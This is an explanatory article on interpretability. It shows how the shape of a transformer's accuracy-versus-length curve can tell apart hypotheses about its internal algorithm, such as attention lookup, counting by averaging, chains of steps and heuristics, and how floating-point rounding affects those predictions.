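# Using Predicted Degradation Curves to Tell Apart Hypotheses About a Neural Network's Internal Algorithm

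## What is a degradation curve, and what can it say about a network's algorithm?

A degradation curve plots a neural network's accuracy, or some other score, against a quantity that makes its task harder, usually the length of the input. Developers use these curves to learn where a model stops being reliable, but the curves can also be evidence about how a network arrives at its answers. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about the steps by which a network turns its input into its output. Two such hypotheses may predict the same outputs on every ordinary input but different curves, with one predicting a slow loss of accuracy and the other no loss. Measuring the curve is then a discriminating test, which is a measurement for which rival hypotheses predict different results.

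### How a transformer processes its input

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters such as brackets. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other positions to each position, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into an answer, such as a yes or no, or a probability for every possible next token.

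Attention is a weighted average. For a given position the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token that the position can draw on. The softmax function turns the logits s₁, …, sₙ into shares that sum to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The share wⱼ is the attention weight of token j. Each token also has a value vector, and the attention step outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With three tokens and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With a hundred tokens, where the first has a logit of 2 and the rest have 0, the first gets a weight of only about 0.07. If all n logits are equal, every token gets a weight of 1/n and attention computes a plain average of the value vectors.

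A transformer's number of layers does not change with the input. The original transformer had six in each of its two stacks and used all of them on both short and long sentences. Vaswani and colleagues contrasted this with recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one after another and so takes as many steps as there are tokens. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) concludes that one set of weights defines a function on inputs of any length (leaving position vectors aside), so a transformer that has learned the right function from short inputs will also handle long ones. It also concludes that a single pass through the layers cannot run a loop whose number of rounds grows with the input. A model that writes its answer token by token partly escapes this limit, because it makes a fresh pass for each token and can store intermediate results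 in the text it writes.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that implement algorithms, which are series of steps that transform internal values to produce an output. A network that implements a particular algorithm should not only give correct answers but also have internal values that correspond to the algorithm's intermediate results, and changing those values should change the output in the way the algorithm implies.

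Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to count from the first to the second. One algorithm finds the two endpoints, reads the last number written, stops if that number equals the upper endpoint, and otherwise adds one. A stored table of answers would produce the same output for every pair it contained. A network may also learn a procedure that a person would not choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

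High accuracy therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. The training range is the set of lengths or difficulties that occurred in the training data, and success there shows only that the network computes the right function on those inputs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, varying only the random initial weights. The trained networks they compared all sorted such lists perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer from each, some networks still sorted without error, while others fell to about zero accuracy, so networks with identical scores had been using at least two different procedures.

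On longer lists, networks that used both attention layers kept nearly perfect accuracy, while networks that relied on one layer became less accurate. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to crowding: when the numbers come from a fixed range, a longer list has smaller gaps between neighbours, and the one-layer networks fail on small gaps. At length 16, lists with such small gaps are too rare to noticeably lower accuracy. A flat curve doesn't always indicate the more elaborate procedure, though. When the same team trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solutions held up better, because the two-layer solutions failed when many values lay close to the minimum, and longer lists contain more such values. Inferring an algorithm from a curve therefore requires deriving the curve that algorithm would produce on that task.

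More training data of the same kind does not necessarily help distinguish the rules a network might have learned. In the bracket experiments that *Patterning* (2026) describes, every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could reach perfect training loss by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals, and a million more strings of those two kinds would not separate the rules. The length of the training strings can also hide a difference between rules. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), their length determines which behaviours become observable at all, and their number determines how reliably a network learns them.

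### The shapes a curve can take

Length generalisation means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) treats it as a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern. The results of such tests fall into a few recurring shapes.

A flat degradation curve means that accuracy does not fall. On the counting task, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on sequences of length 60 or more had near-perfect accuracy up to length 150, the longest they tried.

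Accuracy can degrade gradually, falling a little with each increase in difficulty, or suddenly, holding steady and then collapsing. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports an example of each from a task in which language models must supply the right number of closing parentheses. As the number rose from one to four, CodeLlama-7b, a model specialised for code, scored 99%, 100%, 98% and 87%, while Llama2-7b, a general model of the same size, scored 100%, 100%, 100% and 1%. These curves are coarse because each has only four points. Each correct answer was also a single token containing all the parentheses, so the collapse at four might be due to that particular token and have little to do with counting.

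The last shape is a drop to chance, the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% on a yes-or-no task with equally many cases of each kind. Zhou and colleagues observed it for addition and for parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones), where accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in the training set. A network that scores far below chance must be following a consistent rule, because guessing would not be wrong that often. For example, a network that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets would score near zero on strings where the numbers match but the nesting is faulty.

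None of these shapes identifies an algorithm by itself. A flat curve shows only that performance holds up to the longest input tested. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers in experiments have generalized from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but that performance degrades at long enough lengths. A curve can decline even if the network learned the right procedure. Zhou and colleagues expect some decline even from a good solution, because training is noisy and computers store numbers with finite precision.

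Position vectors may also cause accuracy to drop. If training never used position 200, the vector for that position is arbitrary, and accuracy may collapse there whatever algorithm the network uses. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by packing several examples into each training input and shifting them at random, so that training covered every position. Gatmiry and colleagues left out position vectors.

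### Two hypotheses about brackets

Suppose a transformer receives a string of brackets and has to output whether opening and closing brackets are equally many. Order does not matter.

According to the averaging hypothesis, an attention step gives every bracket the same weight, and opening brackets have the value 1 and closing brackets 0. The output is the proportion of opening brackets, and a feed-forward step checks whether it equals one half. Researchers who build transformers by hand use a similar method. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a construction whose first layer can attend evenly to compute the surplus of opening brackets divided by the position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, reports that it is very common to store a count C as C/n, where n is the input length.

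According to the counting hypothesis, the network keeps an exact running total, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and answers "equal" if the total ends at zero. A recurrent network could do this literally, updating the total once per token. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the hypothesis has to mean that some layer makes the exact total available at each position without stepping through the string.

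The hypotheses make the same predictions for short strings. The hardest unequal string of ten brackets has six of one kind and four of the other. Its proportion is 0.6 (or 0.4) and its total is 2 (or −2), so either procedure would distinguish it from an equal string. As strings get longer, the smallest possible imbalance stays at 2 for the counting procedure but shrinks for the averaging procedure. The table shows the hardest strings with more opening than closing brackets, and assumes the network can distinguish a proportion from one half only if the two differ by at least 0.005.

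| Length of string | Proportion of opening brackets | Final total | Averaging, with a limit of 0.005 | Exact counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 40 | 0.525 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 400 | 0.5025 | 2 | wrong | correct |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 2 | wrong | correct |

The averaging hypothesis predicts a loss only if something limits how finely the network can read the proportion, as the limit of 0.005 does here. In exact arithmetic, 0.501 differs from 0.5 as surely as 0.6 does, so the averaging hypothesis alone predicts a flat curve, just as the counting hypothesis does. The limit is an auxiliary assumption, meaning one that the derivation needs in addition to the hypothesis itself.

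There are good reasons to expect such a limit. Vaswani and colleagues named "reduced effective resolution" as a cost of averaging over positions. More specifically, Yang and colleagues point out that a standard feed-forward step computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from "equal" to "unequal". It has to rise over some interval, and the comparison is exact only outside that interval. Training on strings of up to 40 brackets only rewards the network for making this rise steep enough to separate 0.5 from 0.525. Noise inside the network or rounding in the computer's number format could also impose a limit.

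Even with the limit fixed, the same mechanism can produce a sudden drop or a gradual decline, depending on the test strings. If half the strings are equal and the other half are the hardest unequal ones, averaging with a limit of 0.005 scores 100% up to a length of about 200, then drops straight to 50% because it labels every longer string "equal". If a coin toss decides each bracket instead, most strings are lopsided enough to classify at first, and the error rate rises gradually from about 8% at length 400 to 20% at length 1,000 and two thirds at length 10,000.

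The counting hypothesis also assumes that the network can represent every total it needs. Yang and colleagues point to a theorem that, under common conditions, all the values inside a transformer stay bounded, so a total stored as a plain number cannot grow indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a network can learn a sum that extends to numbers larger than those in training. Such a failure would depend on the size of the total and only indirectly on the length of the string, so a sharper test would use a long string whose total stays small. For example, 499 pairs of the form "()" followed by two opening brackets make a string of 1,000 brackets whose running total never exceeds 2. A counting network should classify this string correctly even if it learned only from short strings, while an averaging network with a limit of 0.005 should classify it as equal. A correct answer would not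 rule out averaging with a finer limit, which would take longer strings or an independent estimate of the limit to exclude.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can check what a curve suggests against the network's internal workings, and they have three common ways of doing so.

Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network to see what depends on it, as Gatmiry and colleagues did with the second attention layer. If the bracket network relies on averaging, disabling the attention step that computes the proportion should ruin its answers at every length, even those where the degradation curve is still flat.

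Activation patching replaces internal values in one run with those from another to test whether the output changes accordingly. If the network uses the stored proportion of opening brackets, copying that proportion from a run on a string with 60% opening brackets into a run on a string of the same length with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets should change the answer from "equal" to "unequal".

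A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the running total, from a network's internal values. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, so a probe may recover the total from a network that never uses it.

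## What curve does each kind of internal algorithm predict?

To derive a degradation curve, one identifies the internal quantity that encodes the answer, such as an attention weight or a stored proportion, and works out how it changes with the input length n. One must also specify how the rest of the network turns that quantity into an answer. Most of the formulas are calculated from an idealised mechanism, so they are predictions of a hypothesis, not measurements of a network.

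### Looking up one item

Many tasks require a network to find one item in its input and ignore the others, for example the largest number in a list. Attention does this by giving the target a higher logit than the distractors. Suppose the target's logit exceeds those of the n − 1 distractors by Δ, and all the distractors have the same logit. The softmax formula then gives the target a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

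Every distractor adds e^(−Δ) to the denominator, however irrelevant it is. With Δ = 8, each adds about 0.0003, and the target's weight is 0.995 at n = 16, 0.74 at n = 1,024 and 0.15 at n = 16,384. The weight falls to one half when n − 1 equals e^Δ, which is at about 3,000 items here. Raising Δ by 1 multiplies that length by about 2.7, so a modest increase in Δ greatly delays the decline, but no fixed Δ prevents it.

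This is attention dispersion, the spreading of attention weight over more tokens as the input grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that it occurs even when the distractors are not equal. Let all the logits lie between m and M, and let δ = M − m be their spread. The numerator of any token's weight is at most e^M, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. Similarly, no weight can fall below e^(−δ)/n. If δ is bounded across all lengths, all weights therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n. δ is bounded in this way for a transformer that reads tokens from a finite vocabulary and consists of continuous steps, because each layer maps a bounded set of vectors to another bounded set. Attention keeps the vectors bounded because a weighted average cannot leave the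 range of the values it averages.

How soon this matters depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's open language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured δ in every attention head (each of the attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). The average was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. A head with a spread of 5.69 cannot give any one of 4,000 tokens more than about 7% of its weight. But the heads varied widely, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B. At a spread of 14.78, e^δ is about 2.6 million, and the lemma doesn't limit the weight until the input is longer than that many tokens. So to predict where a lookup fails, we have to measure δ in the head that performs it. Even then, δ only gives an upper limit for Δ, because the lowest logit may be well below those of the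 tokens that compete with the target for weight.

The same team measured how the accuracy of a lookup changes with the number of items. They trained a network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set, using sets of at most 16 items, and tested it on sets up to 1,024 times as large. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 70.1% at 512, 53.8% at 1,024, 22.6% at 4,096 and 12.4% at 16,384. The attention weights were concentrated on the largest item at the trained sizes and became more uniform as the sets grew.

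Dispersion would explain a gradual decline, but a second cause probably contributed. The values came from the same distribution at every size, so larger sets contained more values close to the maximum, and the head sometimes assigned its highest logit to the wrong item. This resembles the crowding that Gatmiry and colleagues found in sorting networks. Sharpening the attention helps separate the two causes. Dividing all logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which counteracts dispersion but does not correct a wrong ranking. Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature at test time according to how spread out the attention was, without changing the network's parameters. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

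These gains were statistically reliable, but they recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The team also argues that a temperature of zero would lower accuracy, because it puts all the weight on the top-ranked item, which may be the wrong one. Misranking therefore seems to account for a good part of the decline, although a different correction might have recovered more. In Gemma 2B, the test-time correction did not work well on algorithmic tasks written as text, where a number often spans several tokens and attention should not settle on just one. Fine-tuning the model with the correction in place improved accuracy on nearly all of the thirty tasks. This result is harder to interpret as evidence about mechanism, because the fine-tuned model may have learned a different procedure.

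### From attention weight to accuracy

Accuracy can drop abruptly even when attention weight falls smoothly. Suppose the target has the value 1 and the distractors have the value 0, so that the attention step outputs w, and suppose the next feed-forward step answers correctly whenever this output exceeds 0.5. With Δ = 8, the network makes no errors up to about 3,000 items and gets everything wrong beyond that. The degradation curve is therefore flat until a sudden drop, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 would move that drop to about 27,000 items.

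If Δ varies between inputs, with every value from 6 to 10 equally likely, and the threshold stays at 0.5, each input still fails suddenly at a length of about e^Δ. These lengths range from about 400 to 22,000. Within that range, accuracy at length n is the share of inputs that have not yet failed, which is (10 − ln n)/4. Accuracy is 77% at 1,000 items, 50% at 3,000 and 20% at 10,000, and it falls in a straight line when length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Sudden failures at different lengths therefore produce the same average curve as gradual degradation. An experimenter can tell the two apart by lengthening the same input step by step and recording where its answer changes, instead of drawing new inputs at each length.

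The internal quantity can also fall while accuracy stays the same. *Learning What's Missing* (Zsámboki, Levi et al., 2025) studies a task in which a network reads a sequence without repetitions and has to spread its prediction evenly over the absent tokens. The paper considers one-layer networks that give every token equal attention. If such a network scores every absent token above every present one by more than C at lengths 1 and 2, and also satisfies a balance condition, then its margin at length s is at least 2C/s. With C = 6, the guaranteed margin at length 12 is 1. An absent token therefore starts out at least 400 times as likely as a present one but may end up only 2.7 times as likely.

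The margin remains positive, so an absent token still has the highest score. Zsámboki and colleagues trained 260,000 small networks, and the best network in each configuration ranked a present token first less than 0.05% of the time. Matching the even distribution was much harder. A metric based only on the top choice can therefore give a flat curve for a network whose probabilities are getting worse. The experiment used short inputs, with at most 33 distinct tokens, so it does not show how long the top choice would stay correct under noise.

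### Counting by averaging

If an averaging network has to report the exact number of opening brackets, the proportions it stores for neighbouring counts differ by 1/n. Suppose the read-out adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which might come from imperfect training or from rounding, and the network reports the count closest to the noisy value. The answer is right if the noise stays within half a gap in either direction:

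accuracy = 2Φ(1/(2nσ)) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ = 0.001, accuracy is practically 100% at n = 100, 68% at n = 500 and 38% at n = 1,000. At much greater lengths, accuracy approaches 0.4/(nσ), so doubling the length halves it.

The formula contains n and σ only as a product, so changing σ shifts the curve along a logarithmic length axis without changing its shape. The hypothesis can therefore be tested without knowing σ. The cutoff length is the length at which accuracy first falls below a stated level. It is 0.215/σ for a level of 98% and 0.741/σ for 50%, so the second is always about 3.45 times the first. This ratio assumes that σ is the same at every length. If each token contributed independent noise, the noise would partly cancel in the average and σ would shrink as 1/√n. The ratio would then be about 12, and accuracy would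 decline much more slowly.

The prediction also depends on whether the task requires an exact count. If the answer is a smooth function of the proportion, the shrinking gap between neighbouring counts hardly matters. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) trained one-layer transformers to compute one such function, sin(ω(c₀ − c₁)/(c₀ + c₁)), where c₀ and c₁ are the numbers of zeros and ones in the sequence. The error levelled off as test sequences grew. It settled at a lower value when the training sequences had been longer, and at a higher value when ω was larger, which makes the sine wave oscillate faster, so the proportion must be measured more precisely. An averaging mechanism can therefore produce performance that levels off on this task but falls steadily on exact counting.

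### Chains of steps and merging in pairs

A network might work through its input one item at a time, with each step depending on the one before. If every step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the answer, then

accuracy = (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, accuracy is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and below 1% after 5,000. The logarithm of accuracy is proportional to the number of steps, so the curve is a straight line when the accuracy axis is logarithmic. Doubling the length also tests the hypothesis, because it should square the accuracy. A network at 98% should fall to 96%, whereas one that counts by averaging should fall from 98% to about 76%.

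The line is straight only if errors never cancel. In the parity task they do cancel, because two flipped steps restore the right answer. Accuracy is then ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^n, which gives 57% after 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001 and flattens out at 50%. The line would also bend if the error rate per step changed with length, for instance if each step used an attention lookup that became less reliable as the text grew.

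A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take n successive steps in one pass. The chain formula therefore better suits recurrent networks and language models that write out their intermediate results. Within a single pass, a transformer could instead merge neighbouring items in pairs, then merge those pairs into groups of four, and so on, covering up to 2^L items after L layers. A six-layer network could cover 64 items this way, compared with 6 if each layer added only one item.

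Both procedures predict a flat curve followed by a drop. If the items left out make all m possible answers equally likely, accuracy drops to 1/m. Merging in pairs works only for associative operations, such as composing permutations. The limit of 2^L also assumes that each layer merges at most two results. Attention can read many positions at once, so if each layer merged k results, the limit would be k^L. A plain average needs only one layer for any number of items. The length at which accuracy drops is therefore weaker evidence than how that length changes as layers are added. Adding one layer should double the cutoff length if the network merges in pairs and raise it by one item if the network takes one step per layer.

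### Memorised cases and heuristics

A network that has memorised its training cases should be accurate on them and drop to chance just outside the training range. But few tasks are small enough to memorise completely. There are about a million binary strings of length 20, so a network that had memorised a million distinct ones would know 95% of them. At length 25, a million strings are only 3% of the total, so a network that memorised them and guessed on the rest would be about 51% accurate on a yes-or-no task. A network that only memorised would therefore already fail on unseen strings of the longer lengths within the training range. If a network is accurate on new strings of familiar lengths but fails at the next length up, a separate rule for each length is a better explanation than a stored table. Untrained position vectors would cause the same drop, so the drop supports this explanation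 only if training covered the positions that the test uses.

A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the right answer on some inputs. Its accuracy at each length is the share of test inputs it gets right, so the curve depends on the test set as much as on the network. For example, the network that should check the nesting of brackets but only compares their totals accepts every string with k opening and k closing brackets, though exactly one in k + 1 of these strings is correctly nested. If the test samples uniformly from such strings, the heuristic is right 17% of the time at length 10 and 2% at length 100.

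The same network's accuracy rises with length if a coin toss decides each bracket. Longer random strings rarely have exactly equal totals, so the heuristic correctly rejects most of them. Its accuracy is 79% at length 10, 92% at length 100 and 97% at length 1,000. A rising or nearly flat curve therefore does not show that a network uses the right algorithm.

### When theory expects a flat curve

A network running an exact procedure that works the same way at every length should have a flat accuracy curve, perhaps slightly below 100% if it makes a small constant share of errors. Several groups have tried to identify the tasks for which training should produce such a procedure.

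In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a conjecture based on RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. RASP has no loops, and in RASP-L, their restricted version, each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if one RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs. They reasoned that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data. They presented the conjecture as a tool for predicting behaviour, and did not claim that the trained weights resemble those of the program. A flat curve that agrees with the conjecture is therefore not evidence that the network runs that program.

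Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned much of this into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose basic operation is counting the earlier positions that meet a condition. To decide whether a string contains "ab", for example, a C-RASP program marks each "b" that directly follows an "a", counts the marks and accepts the string if there is at least one. Programs may use a token's position only in limited ways, such as looking a fixed distance back or distinguishing odd from even positions.

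The theorem assumes an idealised learner that sees the correct outputs on all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit these outputs perfectly, it picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. In the proof, the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes an error at some finite length. Once the training data cover these lengths, only correct algorithms fit the data.

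Huang and colleagues also trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on those 13. One of the four languages they failed on requires only that the last symbol other than "e" be a "b". In a separate set of eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers could copy a string when no symbol occurred twice but had difficulty when symbols repeated, again as the theory predicts. Recurrent networks did well on all 17 languages in earlier work, so the expected curve depends on the architecture as well as the task.

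These experiments counted a sequence as correct only if every output was correct. This strict scoring can make accuracy fall with length as if the network ran a chain of steps, even if it has no such chain. If each position independently had an error rate of 0.1%, the score at length 150 would be 86%. The near-perfect scores are therefore hard to achieve, though the lengths are modest. A lookup with Δ = 8 still has a weight of 0.95 at 150 items, so success at this length is weak evidence about whether dispersion would eventually cause failure.

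The theory removes dispersion by assumption. Huang and colleagues multiply the logits by the logarithm of the input length, which standard transformers do not do. If the target's logit exceeds every other logit by a before this scaling, its attention weight becomes 1/(1 + (n − 1)n^(−a)) for an input of n items. With a = 2, the weight is 0.999 at 1,024 items and keeps rising as inputs get longer. It stays near one half with a = 1, and is only 0.03 at 1,024 items with a = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues achieve a similar effect by allowing infinitely large model weights. Neither theory supports expecting a flat curve at all input lengths from an ordinary transformer that relies on lookup.

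Counting raises a similar problem. C-RASP can express the majority task, which is to decide whether a string contains more of one symbol than another, so the theorem predicts a flat curve. But Huang and colleagues assume that most internal values have unlimited precision and that feed-forward steps can jump abruptly between outputs, which amounts to setting σ to zero. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* instead assumes that a transformer rounds every value to a fixed finite set, and no single transformer of that kind can solve the majority task at every length. The two theories differ on the same averaging mechanism because they make different assumptions about noise.

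In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) tied length generalisation to a property of the data, namely how few earlier tokens each prediction depends on. In their model, this is a fixed small number k, and the remaining tokens are random filler. One such task is to find an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and report what followed it. They proved that an idealised form of attention generalises to longer inputs on such tasks if it looks only within a limited distance. A suitable numbering of positions can remove this restriction. In their experiments on artificial tasks, length generalisation improved steadily as k became smaller.

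This does not conflict with the finding by Veličković and colleagues that dispersion eventually causes failure on tasks that depend on a few tokens. Golowich and colleagues bound the average error of an idealised model moving from one given length to a longer one, whereas the dispersion result describes ordinary softmax attention as the length grows without limit. An ordinary network can generalise well to ten times its training length and still fail at ten thousand times.

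Huang and colleagues' theorem does not specify how long the training inputs have to be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee gave the first quantitative answers for transformers with one or two layers. They showed that a short string can replace a long one if it preserves the features the network's output depends on, such as the proportions of the different tokens. Two networks that nearly agree on all inputs up to some length N must therefore nearly agree on longer inputs too. For one-layer networks with rounding, N grows with the size of the weights, the vocabulary and the required accuracy. The bound also includes a term 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different logits. With p = 8 and γ = 0.5, this term is 65,536. Izzo and colleagues note that much shorter training inputs may suffice, and their experiments suggest this too.

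So if two hypotheses both describe networks covered by the theorem, and their predictions agree up to length N, their predictions for longer inputs will differ by no more than a small error. A test can tell them apart only at lengths below N, unless one of them involves something the theorem excludes, such as noise that matters more at greater lengths.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, from October 2026, extends this kind of result to deeper networks with fixed precision and no position vectors. If two such networks agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. This is because any difference between them can be described by a machine that never returns to a state it has left, and C is an upper limit on the longest chain of states that machine can pass through.

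Training on random strings of length C is still inefficient, because few of them are sure to run through the whole chain. For a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, the guaranteed minimum share of informative strings is about 1 in 1,000 at length 10, 15% at length 15 and 59% at length 20. A small increase in training length can therefore determine whether a network succeeds on long inputs. In the accompanying experiments, which tested networks at five times their training length, more complex targets needed longer training strings and more of them.

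None of these bounds yet gives a usable length for a particular network. The constants in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* depend on how many values the number format can store, which is huge in ordinary training. For deeper transformers powerful enough to solve the majority task, the required length grows faster than any computable function of the model's complexity. Theory can therefore suggest which tasks allow a flat curve, but an experimenter still has to measure how far the curve stays flat.

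### The predictions side by side

| Mechanism | Predicted curve | Assumptions the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by softmax attention | Attention weight eventually falls as 1/n; accuracy may fall gradually, drop suddenly or stay flat over the tested range | The target's logit advantage does not grow with length; the read-out threshold and its variation between inputs are known |
| Exact counting by averaging | Flat at first, then falling, with accuracy eventually halving at each doubling of length | The read-out noise σ is the same at every length |
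| Chain of n steps | Straight line on a logarithmic accuracy axis | Errors are independent, equally likely at each step and never cancel |
| Merging in pairs over L layers | Flat up to about 2^L items, then a drop | The operation allows regrouping; a layer merges only two results at a time |
| One step per layer | Flat up to L items, then a drop | No layer handles more than one new item |
| Memorised cases | Drop just outside the training range | The stored cases cover the training range; the test uses no untrained position vectors |
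| Heuristic | Equal to the share of test inputs on which the heuristic is right; may fall, stay flat or rise | The make-up of the test set is known at each length |
| Exact procedure that is the same at every length | Flat | Training found the procedure; attention stays sharp enough and internal values stay precise enough |

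## Could rounding error produce the same curve?

As the bracket example showed, a network that counts by averaging loses no accuracy as inputs get longer if the arithmetic is exact. But computers round each result to the nearest number their format can store, and the difference is the rounding error. A gradual loss of accuracy on long inputs may therefore come from the number format and be weak evidence about the algorithm. A network that runs an exact counting procedure in a coarse format can also fail on long inputs, and an experimenter who expects exact counting to give a flat curve would then wrongly reject that hypothesis.

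### The length at which proportions merge

A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, has 8 significant digits, float16 has 11 and float32 has 24. With p significant digits, the stored values between 0.5 and 1 are 2^(−p) apart. The proportions k/n and (k + 1)/n are 1/n apart, so they always round to different values up to n = 2^p. Beyond that length, there are more proportions between 0.5 and 1 than stored values, so some neighbouring proportions round to the same value.

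| Format | Spacing between 0.5 and 1 | Neighbouring proportions start to merge beyond | 0.5 + 1/n rounds to 0.5 from | A counter that adds 1 stalls at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2^(−8), about 0.004 | n = 256 | n = 512 | 256 |
| float16 | 2^(−11), about 0.0005 | n = 2,048 | n = 4,096 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 2^(−24), about 0.00000006 | n ≈ 17 million | n ≈ 34 million | about 17 million |

The fourth column applies to the hardest unequal bracket strings, those with two more opening than closing brackets. Their proportion of opening brackets is 0.5 + 1/n, which rounds to 0.5 once 1/n is no more than half the spacing between stored values just above 0.5. Just below 0.5 the spacing is half as large, so strings with two fewer opening than closing brackets remain distinguishable up to twice the length, or 1,024 in bfloat16. An averaging network limited only by this rounding should therefore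 start to miss a surplus of opening brackets at half the length at which it starts to miss a surplus of closing brackets, a difference that symmetric noise would not produce.

The last column shows what happens to an exact counter. Bfloat16 can store 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. Counting and averaging therefore have the same numerical limit, but it applies to the size of the total in counting and to the length of the string in averaging. Because of this difference, two strings can still tell the hypotheses apart in a coarse format. On the string from the opening section, which has 499 pairs of the form "()" followed by two opening brackets, a bfloat16 counter ends correctly at 2, while a bfloat16 average stores 0.501 as 0.5 and gives the wrong answer. The results are reversed on a string of 300 opening brackets followed by 300 closing ones. A recurrent network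 that updates a bfloat16 total bracket by bracket stalls at 256 on the way up and finishes at −44, while an average that is rounded only once is exactly 0.5.

On a task that asks for the exact number of opening brackets, rounding alone can produce a curve much like the one from random noise. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from n/2 to n, where n is the length, and the only error comes from rounding the proportion to bfloat16 once. Bfloat16 has 128 values between 1/2 and 1 to represent about n/2 possible answers, so beyond a length of 256 accuracy is at most 256/n, which is 50% at 512 and 25% at 1,024. Each doubling of length halves accuracy, as it eventually does under the averaging formula with Gaussian noise. The curves differ near the point where they start to fall. With a single rounding, the 50% cutoff length is about twice the 98% cutoff length, compared with 3.45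 times for Gaussian noise of constant size.

All these lengths assume that the network stores the proportion as a number near one half. If opening brackets instead have the value 1 and closing brackets −1, the average is the surplus divided by n. For the hardest strings this is 2/n, which is close to zero, where floating-point values lie very close together. The algorithm is still averaging, but bfloat16 rounding doesn't merge 2/n with zero at any length an experimenter could test. A prediction about rounding therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes the quantity as well as which quantity it computes.

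### Why real networks do better or worse

A real network represents information in vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and several coarse numbers can jointly encode a finer one. Suppose one coordinate stores the share of opening brackets and another the share of closing brackets. With two extra opening brackets in a total of 1,000, the shares are 0.501 and 0.499. Bfloat16 rounds 0.501 to 0.5 and 0.499 to 0.498, so the surplus is still detectable. Hardware also often adds products in float32 and rounds only the final sum. This matters a great deal for attention, because adding a thousand weights of 0.001 one after another in bfloat16 gives 0.5 instead of 1. Once the sum reaches 0.5, each further weight is too small to change it.

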